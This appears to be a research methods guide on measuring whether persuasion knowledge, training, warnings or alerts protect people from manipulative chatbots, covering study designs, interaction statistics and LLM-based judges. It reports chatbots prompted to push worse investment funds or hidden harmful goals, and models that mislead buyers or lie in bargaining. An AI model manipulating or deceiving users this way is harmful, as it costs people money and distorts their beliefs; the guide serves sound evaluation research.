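Whether training A does more harm than good depends on how much of the advice people receive is manipulative. Suppose 10 pieces in every 100 are. Untrained people accept 72 of the 90 sound pieces and 6 of the 10 manipulative ones. After training A, they accept 54 sound pieces and 4 manipulative ones, so they avoid 2 pieces of manipulative advice but lose 18 pieces of sound advice.

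If half of the advice were manipulative, training A would keep people from accepting ten manipulative pieces and ten sound ones. An experiment with an even mix therefore makes distrust look much less harmful than it would be for users of a mostly honest chatbot. But someone targeted by fraudsters could lose her savings by accepting one piece of bad advice, and she may be right to turn down a lot of good advice to avoid it.

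### Suspecting some tactics and trusting others

Isaac and Grayson asked more than 400 consumers about 20 common advertising and sales tactics before the experiments in *Beyond Skepticism*, which showed that persuasion knowledge can also increase trust. According to Kellogg Insight's *How to Make Ads That Even Savvy Customers Trust* (2017), consumers rated promises to match competitors' prices and to give full refunds as the most trustworthy, and "limited time" offers near the bottom. The journalist Zach Schonbrun reported that 13 of the 20 tactics drew favourable responses.

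In one of the experiments that followed, people saw an advertisement for headphones. Beforehand, some had to think about why a company might use a particular advertising approach, and the others about what they look for in headphones. Those who had thought about a company's reasons liked the advertisement more than the others did when it quoted good reviews from industry experts, but not when it used testimonials from paid actors.

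This shows that people distinguish between types of tactic, but not that they can tell honest uses of a tactic from deceptive ones. A chatbot can invent an expert review as easily as it can quote one, and a person who has learned to trust expert reviews would be easier to fool with a fake. Conversely, some limited-time offers do end on the stated date. A test of discernment should therefore include false versions of the tactics people trust and true versions of the ones they don't.

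A lesson on chatbot manipulation that covers only manipulative tricks could make people more suspicious in general, a side effect that Isaac and Grayson investigated in 2020. An evaluator should compare such a lesson with a balanced version that also explains, for example, why a refund guarantee is some evidence of quality.

### A choice with a right answer

To score people's discernment, the evaluator has to know which advice is sound. That is difficult for political opinions but can be easy for investments, as *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) showed with 2,300 people acting as investors.

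Each investor decided how much of an income of 100 units to put into an index fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two invented funds that tracked the same index. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. Before any growth, someone who invests 40 units per period keeps

(40 − 2) × 0.91 = 34.6 units with the first fund, and (40 − 6) × 0.97 = 33.0 with the second.

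For someone who invests all 100 units, the second fund is better (91.2 against 89.2). Both funds follow the same index, so the better one stays ahead whatever the market does, and the right choice doesn't depend on attitude to risk.

Some investors chose alone. Others first talked to a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, instructed to promote one of the two funds, picked at random. The researchers gave it the fees and the amount invested, but no persuasion tactics. The chatbot therefore gave good advice to about half of the investors who talked to it and bad advice to the rest.

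A second version of the chatbot was presented as coming from the investor's bank. Two further groups talked to human advisers, who earned a £2.50 commission if the investor chose the fund the adviser had to promote. The table shows the share of investors who chose the better fund, which was 63.7% without advice.

| Adviser | When the adviser promoted the better fund | When the adviser promoted the worse fund |
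|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Untrained person | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The first chatbot raised the share of good choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 when it promoted the worse one. The bank's chatbot was more persuasive than untrained people in both directions, by 9.9 and 13.6 points. Professionals came closer to matching the chatbots, but Greubel and colleagues treat that comparison as exploratory because only 200 investors spoke to a professional.

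These figures also give a rough estimate of sensitivity. Investors who talked to the first chatbot chose the fund it promoted 87.2% of the time when that was good advice and 65.6% of the time when it was bad, which gives a *d′* of 0.73. Investors without advice would have picked a randomly promoted fund 63.7% of the time if it was the better one and 36.3% if it was the worse one, for a *d′* of 0.70. So investors often followed the chatbot, but they were about as good at telling the two funds apart as those without advice.

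### What disclosing the bank's interest changed

Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. Greubel and colleagues expected this to make people sceptical and weaken the chatbot's influence in both directions, but they did not find either effect. The two chatbots' results differed by 2.8 points when they promoted the better fund and 0.8 points when they promoted the worse one, and neither difference was statistically significant.

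This result is more informative than the failure of a "Sponsored" label in the AI bookshop because the experiment included both good and bad advice. If the disclosure had made people distrust the bank in general, fewer would have followed even its good advice, whereas better judgement would have reduced only the number who followed its bad advice.

Investors weren't told which fund earned the bonus, which may be one reason for the lack of effect. They could have guessed it was the one the chatbot recommended, but they may have thought the bank gained either way. Some people may also trust a bank more than an unnamed chatbot, which could have offset any suspicion. An evaluator could separate these explanations by naming the fund that pays the bonus and including a bank with no interest in the choice.

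Being good at the task wasn't enough to protect people from biased advice. Among investors who had put in enough money to make the second fund the better choice, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only 48.4% did when the first chatbot promoted the worse fund. Greubel and colleagues question whether financial literacy is enough to protect investors from such advice.

However, many of these investors may have been right by luck. Among those for whom the first fund was better, only 28.1% chose correctly without advice. Most people in both groups picked the fund with the lower percentage fee, a sensible rule of thumb that gives the right answer for only one group. People who had worked out the answer might have been harder to mislead.

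### Learning how a language model works

Another approach is to teach people about the technology. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested LLMimic, a 15-minute tutorial in which the user plays a language model in training. The user goes through simplified versions of the main training stages, first predicting the next word in a sentence, then imitating example answers, and finally choosing between pairs of acceptable answers to earn a reward. The tutorial also shows how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

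The study had 274 US participants. About half took the tutorial, and the rest watched a video about the history of AI. Each then talked to one of three chatbots. The first asked for a donation to Save the Children, the second tried to get money for no particular cause, by any means, and the third recommended hotels in New York and prioritized some of them as "Featured". Participants knew that no real money would change hands.

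| What counted as being persuaded | Video | LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Donating to the charity | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Giving money to the malicious chatbot | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Choosing the promoted hotel | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All three combined | 59.4% | 48.2% |

After adjusting for the scenario and participants' backgrounds, Fan and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.58 for LLMimic (95% interval 0.34 to 0.99). The odds are the share of people persuaded divided by the share not persuaded, so the tutorial cut the odds by 42%. The overall share of people persuaded fell by less, about a fifth. The interval reaches almost to 1, so the effect could be very small.

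Most trained participants still donated to the charity, but the share who did fell by 6.7 points, about as much as the share who paid the malicious chatbot (6.2 points). If the charity's appeal counts as sound and the malicious one as manipulative, *d′* was 1.16 after the video and 1.14 after LLMimic. Training A showed almost exactly the same pattern. Fan and colleagues accept that the tutorial seems to build general resistance, which could also reduce the benefits of honest persuasion.

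The amounts people paid are more encouraging. Among those who paid, people who had done the LLMimic tutorial gave more to the charity and less to the malicious chatbot than people who had watched the video. The tutorial may have changed who paid, which could bias this comparison, but the result is similar when non-payers are counted as zero. On that measure, the average donation to the charity was about $47 after the video and $50 after LLMimic, and the average payment to the malicious chatbot was about $20 after the video and $11 after LLMimic. The money was imaginary and the malicious scenario had only 76 people, so these results are a reason to repeat the study but not good evidence of discernment.

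The biggest fall was for hotels, and it is the hardest to interpret. Fan and colleagues classify the hotel chatbot as ethical, but the AI model they used to label its sentences marked 15% as relying on scarcity and 23% as relying on biased information. Turning down its suggestion may therefore have been good judgement. This can't be checked, because the choice of hotel, unlike the choice between the two funds, had no right answer.

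The tutorial raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy from 51.4 to 55.2 out of 70. But higher ratings didn't predict resistance to persuasion or explain the tutorial's effect. Agreement barely changed on the two statements, out of ten, about noticing and preventing AI influence.

### Warning people in advance

Forewarning means telling people that someone may try to persuade them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued about politics. Some first read a short warning that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. The warnings cut the change in people's opinions by 48%. In the second experiment, also stating which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant difference.

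The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI, which fell by 0.8 points out of 100. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warnings protected people specifically against political persuasion. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, because a person could still trust AI to draft her emails while discounting all its political arguments, including the sound ones. Testing for this would require exposing people to honest persuasion, which Orchinik and Rand leave to future research.

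### Inoculation and its critics

Inoculation goes further than a warning. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* compares it to a vaccine and describes two parts: warning people that their views will be attacked, and refuting the attack's arguments in advance. Many newer versions use games or videos to teach people about manipulation techniques that recur across topics.

Researchers have disagreed about whether inoculation improves judgement. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports in its review that one reanalysis of inoculation games found more scepticism without better discrimination between true and false news, as with training A. But *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) covered 33 experiments with 37,025 people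 and found that both games and videos improved discrimination. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, quotes its conclusion that inoculation did so "without inducing response bias", meaning without making people more inclined to call everything false.

Another meta-analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, combined 42 studies. Inoculated people rated misinformation as less credible by 0.36 standard deviations and real information as more credible by 0.20. The larger analyses therefore suggest that inoculation improves judgement, at least of news and similar claims.

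There is less evidence about AI persuasion. Guo and colleagues asked 749 US adults to rate how believable 20 claims were. Seven of the claims were true, and the other 13 were false and written by an AI. Some participants first learned about 13 groups of persuasion strategies common in misinformation. One version of this briefing added that using such a strategy doesn't make a claim false.

On a seven-point scale, people who had read that version believed false claims 0.23 points less than people with no briefing, and believed true claims just as much. The gap in belief between true and false claims therefore grew by 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant. For claims on topics they found unfamiliar, it grew by 0.42 points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.80). This suggests that knowledge of persuasion may help most when people can't check a claim against what they already know. But people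 rated their familiarity after the briefing, so the briefing might have influenced their ratings, and more people dropped out of the long briefings (15% compared with 8%).

Guo and colleagues also calculated how often a participant would rate a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. The briefing raised this from 76% to 80%. The measure is useful for evaluators who collect ratings because it isn't affected by how generously people rate claims overall and doesn't require a cut-off between accepting and rejecting a claim.

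### Briefings and alerts in a live conversation

Judging a list of claims is easier than dealing with a chatbot that is usually helpful. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that used manipulation at ten fixed points. For example, it described one hotel warmly and a cheaper, better-rated one in a single flat sentence.

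Without any help, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative suggestions. A briefing beforehand on five kinds of manipulation did not significantly reduce this figure. An animated dog that barked when a separate program detected manipulation lowered it to 53.7%, but a version that also made people type a response had no significant effect.

The dog's success doesn't show that people became more discerning, because the program detected the manipulation for them. Participants could flag any message they thought manipulative, and 80% never flagged a manipulative one. If the program raised false alarms, people might also reject good suggestions. The conversations also included choices after ordinary replies, so comparing those choices between groups would show whether the alerts made people less likely to follow harmless advice. With about 30 people per group, the comparison would reveal only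 a large difference.

### Making honest and manipulative advice comparable

The two kinds of advice should differ as little as possible apart from the manipulation. In the LLMimic study, one chatbot represented a famous charity and another had no cause, so people could tell them apart without recognising any tactic. When advising on headphones, the two chatbots should sound equally enthusiastic, write about the same amount and recommend the same models equally often.

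Evaluators also have to decide what makes advice bad. Greubel and colleagues varied whether the recommended fund was the better one. But a chatbot can also use flattery to sell the better product, or recommend the worse one by honest mistake. Varying the tactics and the product separately gives four conditions:

| | Recommends the better headphones | Recommends the worse headphones |
|---|---|---|
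| Honest reasons | People should accept | People who know the topic may spot the mistake |
| Flattery and false deadlines | People can accept the product and ignore the tactics | People should reject |

If an evaluator uses only the top left and bottom right conditions, a participant who does well may have recognised the tactics or may just know about headphones. The bottom left condition is especially useful for detecting overcorrection. A participant who refuses good headphones merely because the chatbot flattered her is still basing her choice on the flattery.

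Showing each participant several conversations gives a separate discernment score for each person, but a participant who catches the chatbot lying in the first conversation will probably doubt an honest one that follows. Randomising the order doesn't remove this effect, although evaluators can detect it by comparing people's first conversations with their later ones. Giving each person just one conversation avoids the problem, but the evaluator then needs many more participants and can measure discernment only for groups.

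## Sample size and analysis

A few hundred participants are enough to show that a chatbot changes people's opinions. Showing that it has a smaller effect on people who know more about persuasion can take several thousand, because the evaluator has to estimate the difference between two effects.

### The regression

Suppose half of the participants talk to a chatbot that promotes the Model A headphones, and the other half have an unrelated conversation. Everyone rates the headphones from 0 to 100 before and after, and took a test of persuasion knowledge some weeks earlier. The evaluator can then fit this model:

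final rating = *a* + *b* × chatbot + *c* × knowledge + *d* × chatbot × knowledge + *e* × first rating + error

Here "chatbot" is 1 for people who talked to the persuasive chatbot and 0 for the control group, and "knowledge" is 1 for people who scored in the top half on the test and 0 for everyone else. Suppose the estimates are *b* = 9, *c* = −2 and *d* = −4.

- *b* means that the chatbot raised the ratings of less knowledgeable people by 9 points.
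- *c* means that, in the control group, knowledgeable people gave final ratings 2 points lower than less knowledgeable people with the same first rating.
- *d* means that the chatbot's effect was 4 points smaller among knowledgeable people, so it raised their ratings by only 5.

The other two terms set the general level of the ratings (*a*) and allow for where each person started (*e*). Statisticians call *d* the interaction, and it shows whether the effect depends on knowledge.

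Readers can easily mistake *b* for the chatbot's average effect. A reader of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog described a hospital study that made this mistake. Its estimates implied that leadership improved learning from safety incidents in small hospitals and had no effect in large ones, but the study concluded that leadership mattered in general. Coding knowledge as −0.5 and 0.5 makes *b* the average effect (7 points) when the groups are equal in size, and leaves *d* at −4.

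### Why an interaction needs so many people

The sample size depends on how much final ratings vary among people who started from the same opinion. In the disclosure experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, this residual standard deviation was about 19.5 points. Evaluators usually aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. With two equal arms,

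people needed = 4 × (2.8 × 19.5 ÷ difference)².

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the usual cut-off for significance, and 0.84, for 80% power. An evaluator needs about 260 people in total to detect the 6.8-point difference that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found between two arms.

Now suppose the effect is 8.5 points among less knowledgeable people and 5.1 among knowledgeable ones. The average is still 6.8, but the effects differ by 3.4 points. For an interaction between two equal groups, the 4 in the formula becomes 16, and the evaluator needs about 4,100 people.

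*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2018) made this factor of sixteen well known. The number of people needed quadruples because each of the four averages in the comparison comes from only a quarter of the sample, which doubles the uncertainty. It quadruples again because the interaction is half as large as the average effect.

A study with 260 people would have only about a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. A significant result would also be misleading, because the estimated difference would have to be at least 9.5 points to reach significance, while the true difference is 3.4. Gelman calculates that significant estimates in this situation are, on average, more than three times too large.

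The factor isn't always sixteen, as Gelman's 2023 follow-up, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction, explained*, makes clear. It depends on how much the effect varies:

| Effect, less knowledgeable | Effect, more knowledgeable | Difference | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 4,100 |
| 10.2 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 1,030 |
| 13.6 | 0 | 13.6 | 260 |

An evaluator who expects knowledge to protect people completely can therefore use a small study, but that is a strong assumption. By the same formula, with the 991 people in its two disclosure arms, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment could have detected a difference between two knowledge groups only if it were at least about 6.9 points, as large as the average effect of the disclosure.

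### Ways to need fewer people

The easiest way to reduce the sample size is to ask for people's opinions before the conversation as well as after it. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, final opinions had a standard deviation of 27.1 points before adjusting for first opinions. Without first opinions to adjust for, the evaluator would need about 8,000 people instead of 4,100.

Researchers have worried that people who answer a question twice will try to be consistent. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, found no such bias in six experiments. But Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran a larger test with 13,163 Americans and found that asking the question before the treatment as well as after shrank effects by about 20% (95%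 interval 12% to 29%). The extra question also cut the uncertainty of the estimates roughly in half.

The trade is usually worth making. If the 3.4-point difference shrinks by a fifth, the evaluator needs about 6,400 people, which is still fewer than 8,000. However, a chatbot that moves people by 10 points might appear to move them by 8. An evaluator who cares about the exact size of the effect could therefore leave out the first question for a random part of the sample.

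Recruiting by knowledge level helps when knowledge is rare. If only one person in ten scores high on the knowledge test, an ordinary sample would have to include about 11,500 people. Testing about 20,000 people first and inviting equal numbers of high and low scorers brings the experiment back down to 4,100 people. That costs less if the test takes two minutes and the experiment takes twenty. The evaluator would then have to reweight the average effect before applying it to the public.

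Splitting people into two groups also wastes information, because it treats someone just above the middle like an expert. If scores follow a bell curve and the effect changes steadily with knowledge, using the full score reduces the number of people needed from 4,100 to about 2,600. Inviting only the top and bottom thirds reduces it further, to about 1,800, but the study then can't show what happens in between. A narrow range of knowledge raises the number needed, as MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?* notes, so a class of marketing students would be a poor sample.

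### Measured knowledge and assigned knowledge

A chatbot may have less effect on people who score high on a test of persuasion knowledge because they are older, better educated or more attached to their opinions, rather than because they know more about persuasion. *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators* (Bansak, 2017) separates two questions that researchers often confuse: whether an effect differs between groups, and whether changing the trait that defines the groups would change the effect.

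His example is a training programme for local officials that works better in towns with more officials per person. A government deciding where to run the programme can choose those towns. But it can't conclude that hiring more officials would make the programme work better elsewhere, because towns with many officials may also be richer.

Testing participants' knowledge of persuasion before they talk to a chatbot can support the claim that high scorers are harder for it to persuade. This is enough for a company deciding which users need extra protection. The claim that teaching people about persuasion would protect them needs an experiment that gives a lesson to randomly chosen participants. The result would apply only to that lesson, since fifteen minutes of instruction may not have the same effect as ten years of working in sales.

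Evaluators who can't assign knowledge of persuasion can adjust for age, education and initial opinions. The regression should include the product of chatbot and age as well as age itself, because age alone allows older people to give different ratings but doesn't allow the chatbot to affect them differently. The adjustment removes the bias only if the evaluator has measured every trait that matters and the sample includes both knowledgeable and less knowledgeable people of each age and education level.

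An experiment with a lesson also needs a large sample. The methods blog Data Colada gives the example of a two-group study of 100 people and a follow-up that adds a second factor, which weakens the original effect by 70%. The follow-up needs 800 people to match the first study's power.

The timing of the persuasion test also affects the analysis. Testing people before the conversation may put them on guard, but if they are tested afterwards, the conversation can change their scores. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs*, show that, without further assumptions, neither order reveals even whether the true interaction is positive or negative. They recommend calculating how the answer would change if the timing had influenced 5% or 20% of participants, for example. They cite recent experiments in which the timing made little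 difference.

### Don't divide participants by whether they noticed

The difference between people who noticed the persuasion and people who didn't isn't necessarily the effect of noticing. In an invented example, 200 people talk to the chatbot, half of them wary by nature and half trusting. The chatbot moves each wary person by 4 points and each trusting person by 12, whether or not they notice the persuasion.

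| | Noticed | Didn't notice | Change in opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wary people | 80 | 20 | 4 |
| Trusting people | 20 | 80 | 12 |
| Average change | 5.6 | 10.4 | |

People who noticed the manipulation changed their views about half as much as people who didn't, but noticing had no effect. Most of those who noticed were wary people, who would have changed their views less anyway.

Adding a control group doesn't solve this. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) shows that dividing participants by anything the treatment could have changed undoes the random assignment. In the paper's experiment, 1,182 Americans said whether they would vote to keep a Colorado judge in office. Some had read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee, which lowered support by 0.21 points on a four-point scale.

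Montgomery and colleagues then divided people by how close they felt to the judge politically, which they had asked after some people read about Trump's endorsement of her. The endorsement now seemed to raise support by 0.26 points among people who felt close to her and lower it by 0.46 points among the rest. But the endorsement had made her look more conservative, so people who felt close to her after reading about it were more conservative than people who felt close to her without reading about it. The analysis was therefore comparing different kinds of people.

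Dropping participants who guess the study's purpose or fail an attention check after the conversation causes the same problem. Montgomery and colleagues found some version of this mistake in 35 of 75 experiments published in three leading political science journals. They add that a statistical test can't rule out the bias. Even if equal numbers of people notice something in both arms, the two groups may be different kinds of people.

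The safe approach is to compare everyone assigned to each arm and to report whether people noticed the manipulation as a separate result. To measure the effect of noticing, the evaluator can make it easier or harder for randomly chosen people, for example by distracting some of them during the conversation.

### Claims about why an effect occurs

Mediation analysis is meant to separate the part of an effect that works through an intermediate step from the part that doesn't. An evaluator might use it to claim that a disclosure protects people by helping them recognise persuasion. A common method estimates the part that works through recognition as the disclosure's effect on recognition times the apparent effect of recognition on opinion.

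In the invented example, suppose a disclosure increases the share of people who notice from 50% to 75%. The apparent effect of noticing is 5.6 − 10.4 = −4.8 points, so the method would credit noticing with a reduction of about

0.25 × 4.8 = 1.2 points.

The true figure is zero. The method is valid only if no unmeasured trait influences both recognition and opinion, but wariness is unmeasured and influences both. Randomly assigning the disclosure doesn't solve this, because recognition isn't randomly assigned.

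Question order matters too. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about counterarguing and anger after the final opinion question, so a participant's opinion could have influenced those answers. They say they can't make formal causal claims about the chain of effects, though the pattern fits persuasion knowledge.

Randomising the intermediate step provides better evidence, but it is hard to change recognition without changing anything else. A warning may also make people angry, and a distraction may stop them from following the arguments. Montgomery and colleagues suggest either testing different versions of the treatment or reporting how strong an unmeasured trait would have to be to overturn the result.

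### The choice of scale can create a difference

Suppose a chatbot raises the share of knowledgeable people who choose the promoted headphones from 20% to 40%, and the share of less knowledgeable people from 50% to 70%. Both rose by 20 percentage points, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on knowledge. But many researchers would analyse a yes-or-no choice with logistic regression, which compares odds:

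- For knowledgeable people, the odds rose from 0.25 to 0.67, an odds ratio of 2.67.
- For less knowledgeable people, they rose from 1 to 2.33, an odds ratio of 2.33.

On this scale, the chatbot had *more* influence on knowledgeable people. Both descriptions are correct. The reverse can also happen, because an odds ratio of 2.67 takes a group from 5% to 12% (7 percentage points) or from 50% to 73% (23 percentage points).

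Percentage points are usually better for evaluating harm, since they show how many more people in each group made the promoted choice. Bansak also uses differences throughout, but notes that an interaction can appear on one scale and not another. The evaluator should choose the scale before seeing the data and publish all four percentages so that readers can calculate other comparisons.

Ratings from 0 to 100 have a similar problem near their ends. If knowledgeable people already rate the headphones much higher than others do, their ratings have less room to rise, and they will seem resistant even if they believed everything the chatbot said. Evaluators can check for this in a pilot and choose products or policies that both groups rate near the middle. They can also randomise which side the chatbot argues for, so that people with high ratings have room to move down.

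Effects can also be missed when many answers are at the bottom of a scale. Average anger in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment was between 1.7 and 1.9 on a scale that starts at 1, so many people must have chosen the lowest answer. Mild irritation might not have been enough to make them choose a higher one.

### Unreliable tests of knowledge

A test score reflects what someone knows plus some luck. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Random errors put some knowledgeable people in the wrong group and make the two groups look more alike. Under the same assumptions as before (a bell curve and a steady effect), the evaluator has to divide the original sample size by the reliability to get the number of people needed. With a reliability of 0.7, the evaluator needs about 5,900 people instead of 4,100.

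One reader told Gelman that sixteen is too optimistic for this reason, and added that participants often don't fully receive the treatment. About a fifth of the people who saw the intent disclosure couldn't recall it correctly. Money may therefore be better spent on a longer knowledge test than on more participants. An unreliable test also makes it more tempting to conclude that knowledge doesn't matter, when researchers have hardly measured it.

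### Several topics and many tests

A study with one topic can't separate the effects of knowledge of persuasion from effects specific to that topic. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used 60 policies, and their model allowed average opinions to differ between policies. An evaluator who wants to generalise to other topics should also let the chatbot's effect, and its interaction with knowledge, vary by topic.

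They also estimated that the intent disclosure reduced persuasion on all 60 policies. Each policy had only about eight people in each arm, and the method (partial pooling) pulls these noisy estimates towards the overall average. The result is therefore good evidence that the effect didn't come entirely from a few policies, but weak evidence about any single policy.

If an evaluator tests ten unrelated traits that make no difference, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant. The Holm correction, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used, reduces this risk by making the tests stricter. With ten tests, the smallest *p*-value has to be below 0.05 ÷ 10, the next below 0.05 ÷ 9, and so on until one fails. The stricter thresholds make real interactions harder to detect, so it is best to name one or two important ones in advance and call the rest exploratory.

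Data Colada also warns against claiming an interaction because the effect is significant in one group and not in the other. Suppose the chatbot moves less knowledgeable people by 5 points and knowledgeable people by 3, each with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 2. Only the first effect is significant. But the difference between the two effects is 2 points with a standard error of 2.8, so it could easily be due to chance.

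A non-significant interaction doesn't show that knowledge makes no difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether the disclosure's effect on anger depended on people's initial opinion of the policy. The estimated change in that effect between a neutral person and a full supporter was 0.22 points, which wasn't significant. The 95% interval ran from about −0.05 to 0.49, so the data are compatible with no change or with one about three times the disclosure's average effect on anger, which was 0.15 points compared with no disclosure.

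To claim that knowledge of persuasion hardly matters, the evaluator needs an equivalence test of the interaction. Even if the true difference is zero, the test requires about 4,500 people for 80% power to rule out differences of 3.4 points or more in either direction.

### People who take surveys for a living

Participants from online panels can be very experienced at taking surveys. In Jordan and colleagues' samples, the typical person on Prolific had taken at least 30 surveys in the past month, and the typical person on Lucid at least 15. The typical person on AmeriSpeak, which recruits people at random and limits how often they take part, had taken 2.

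Jordan and colleagues found that asking for opinions twice shrank effects by similar amounts among more and less experienced survey-takers. That is reassuring about the method, but it doesn't show whether experienced survey-takers are more suspicious of a chatbot. Evaluators should ask participants how many surveys they take and whether they have been in studies that involved deception. If money allows, they should also run part of the experiment on a panel like AmeriSpeak.

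Some participants now let an AI write for them. A detector flagged 92 of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's 1,500 participants (6.1%) for this. Excluding them raised the disclosure's estimated effect slightly, from 6.8 points to 7.2. But most of the flagged text came from the conversation, so excluding these people also divides participants by something that happened after random assignment, which can bias the estimate. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr rightly kept them in the main result and reported the 7.2-point estimate as a check. The study's attention checks can't cause this bias because they came before random assignment.

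### What to report

A reader can judge a claim about knowledge and manipulation only if the report states:

- who took part, how the evaluator recruited them, and how experienced they were with surveys
- which model they talked to, what instructions it had, and what participants were told about it
- which kind of knowledge the study measured or taught, with the exact questions or lesson, their timing and the reliability of the test
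- how many people were in each combination of arm and knowledge group, with their average opinions before and after (or the percentage who made each choice)
- the estimated difference between the groups' effects, with its confidence interval and scale, and the smallest difference that the study had a good chance of detecting
- every trait, topic and outcome that the evaluator tested, and which of these tests were planned in advance
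- how many people in each arm dropped out or were excluded, why, and whether this happened before or after random assignment
- how many people in each arm noticed the persuasion, including the control group

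## Using simulated audiences and automated scores

An evaluator who wants to compare knowledge groups across several chatbots may need thousands of participants per chatbot. Language models can simulate that many conversations quickly and cheaply. Evaluators use these models to play the audience, label manipulative tactics in transcripts, and predict how much a conversation changed someone's opinion. A model that does one of these tasks well may do the others badly.

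### Labelling tactics and predicting belief change

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested labelling and prediction on the same set of real conversations, which they call PUPPET. They asked 1,035 people in the US and UK to pick an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discuss it with GPT-4o for five to ten rounds. Each participant's chatbot had a hidden harmful goal, a hidden benign goal or no hidden goal. Before and after the chat, participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100. For the investing question, the belief was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

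The researchers then had GPT-4o score every transcript using prompts from four earlier projects on detecting manipulation or rating persuasion. Eight of the nine scores correlated with the size of people's belief change at between −0.05 and 0.04, none distinguishable from zero. The exception was a general rating of persuasiveness, with a correlation of 0.14.

The detectors may still have identified manipulative tactics correctly. But the tactics a chatbot used did not reliably predict how much it influenced people, as in Google DeepMind's evaluation.

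Asking models to predict the change directly worked better. Four models read each transcript and the participant's first rating, then predicted the second. Their predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46.

These predictions are still not accurate enough to replace the second rating. The best model's root mean square error was 20 points, while the actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average change for everyone would have been only slightly worse. Some of the correlation may also reflect the limits of the scale, so an evaluator should check whether a model beats a simple regression that uses only the first rating.

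Adding participants' demographics and personality scores did not consistently improve the predictions. The models' average errors were small but could matter when comparing groups. Llama 3.1, for example, overestimated the average change by 2.8 points, nearly as much as the 3.4-point difference between knowledge groups in the sample-size example. Its overestimate was larger when the chatbot's goal was harmful, which would make harmful chatbots look more effective than they are.

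### When the same model plays the user and the judge

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a fully simulated study, found almost the opposite. GPT-4o played users with assigned psychological weaknesses in 13,000 conversations with 13 chatbots, and also judged the conversations. Higher manipulation scores went with lower resistance from the simulated users (a correlation of −0.89).

The contrast with PUPPET is partly due to averaging. Each of the 65 data points in this correlation is the mean of 200 conversations, which removes most of the variation between individuals. A more serious problem is that GPT-4o both plays the users and rates resistance. If it associates anxiety with giving in to emotional blackmail, it may give in when playing an anxious user and also rate resistance as low. The correlation would then reflect this association in GPT-4o.

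The judge read the chatbots' private reasoning as well as their replies. That can help reveal a hidden strategy, but real users can't respond to reasoning they never see.

### One test doesn't rank models for another

Even a reliable score may apply only to the task that produced it. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six environments. In the sales environment, a scripted buyer asked five factual questions about a product, and the score was the share of misleading or false answers. The other environments involved bargaining, debating, contributing to a common fund, rating job candidates and sorting emails. The study used fixed rules to calculate the scores, so they didn't depend on an AI judge's opinion of what counts as manipulation.

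The researchers ranked the models in each of the first five environments. The rankings hardly agreed, with an average rank correlation of 0.055. The most manipulative model in the debates was the least manipulative in sales.

With only six models, the correlation between any two environments is very imprecise. The scores also measure different things, so some disagreement is unsurprising. The debate score is how often a model shifted a simulated jury's beliefs, which is closer to efficacy, while the sales score counts what the model said. Still, an evaluator can't assume that a model that sells headphones honestly will also be honest in a political debate.

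The conditions that encouraged manipulation also differed between sales and bargaining. In sales, the models' answers depended mostly on the quality of the product, since an honest description of a defective one would lose the sale. A sales test that uses only good products could therefore miss the manipulation. In bargaining, penalties for lying mattered most.

### What changed when people replaced a bot

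In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested the same persuasion game on a simulated audience and on people. The persuader had to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing some facts about the proposals and withholding others. The persuader could see what the target knew and valued in the "revealed" condition, but had to ask or guess in the "hidden" condition.

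In the first experiment, the target was a bot that always chose the best proposal according to its assigned values and the facts it had. In the second, the targets were people with assigned values, and in the third, they were people using their own values. The table shows how often OpenAI's o3 and human persuaders succeeded.

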